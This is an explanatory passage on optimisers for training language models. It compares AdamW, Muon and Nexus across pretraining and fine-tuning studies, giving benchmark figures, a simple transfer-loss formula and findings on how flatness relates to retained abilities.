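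*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimisers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights, with settings tuned separately for each optimiser. The tuning mattered because changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe could make training twice as fast. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion weights the speedup was about 1.1 times.

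Training loss and validation loss followed roughly the same trend for every optimiser, as one would expect with fresh data. In the smaller models, lower loss also came with higher accuracy on a test of choosing the best continuation of a passage. In the largest models, trained on 193 billion tokens, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW but no advantage in average accuracy across ten benchmarks (66.98% against 67.15%). The difference in loss may have been too small to show up in such noisy tests.

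The ranking of optimisers also depends on how the models are trained. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Semenov and colleagues found that two other methods performed better than Muon. Wen and colleagues suggest that this was largely because the batches were smaller, which favours methods that average out gradient noise.

*Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether an optimiser can improve other abilities at equal pre-training loss. Its method takes several small steps in succession, each on a different batch, and passes the total movement to AdamW as if it were a single gradient. This favours weights at which the gradients from different batches point in similar directions. The table gives results for a model with 3 billion weights.

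| Measure | AdamW | AdamW with Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training validation loss | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| Average accuracy on eight benchmarks | 37.1% | 40.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 32.8% | 29.6% |

More than half of the average gain came from GSM8K, and the gain on the other seven benchmarks was about 1.5 points. However, the loss on the correct answers fell on all eight, so the improvement was not confined to GSM8K. In the same setting, Muon raised average accuracy by 2.3 points but also lowered the pre-training loss by 0.029, so its advantage may come mostly from better optimisation.

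Chen and colleagues explain the result by how far apart the best weights for different sources of text are. In a simplified model where every source has a bowl-shaped loss, the expected loss on a new task is

pre-training loss + aσ²/K,

where a is the curvature, σ² is the variance of the sources' best weights and K is the number of sources. At equal pre-training loss, a smaller σ² gives better transfer. With a = σ² = 1, the extra term is 0.5 for two sources but only 0.02 for fifty, so this model predicts little benefit when pre-training covers many sources. It also assumes that new tasks resemble the pre-training sources, which may not hold for mathematics problems.

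Fine-tuning also complicates comparisons between optimisers, because the result depends on which one the developer uses at each stage. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found that switching from Adam to Muon for fine-tuning harmed performance, apparently by disrupting what the model had already learned. The harm was smaller when they limited how much fine-tuning could change the weights. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), a small model pre-trained with AdamW had an average loss on general text of 3.30 after fine-tuning with AdamW and 3.37 to 3.42 after fine-tuning with versions of Muon.

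*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) avoids the mismatch by using the same optimiser for both stages. In this setup, Muon balanced learning and forgetting better than AdamW on general instructions. It did slightly better on code and slightly worse on mathematics.

Flatness may help to predict what a model retains. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared eight models fine-tuned with Muon or AdamW on four data sets. The Muon models were flatter and followed general instructions better on all four. Across the eight models, instruction-following had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the trace of the Hessian and −0.36 with the loss. But in a separate comparison of models fine-tuned for different numbers of epochs, sharper models tended to do better on the task they were trained on. A developer who wants a specialist model may therefore prefer a different solution from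 one who wants to preserve general abilities.
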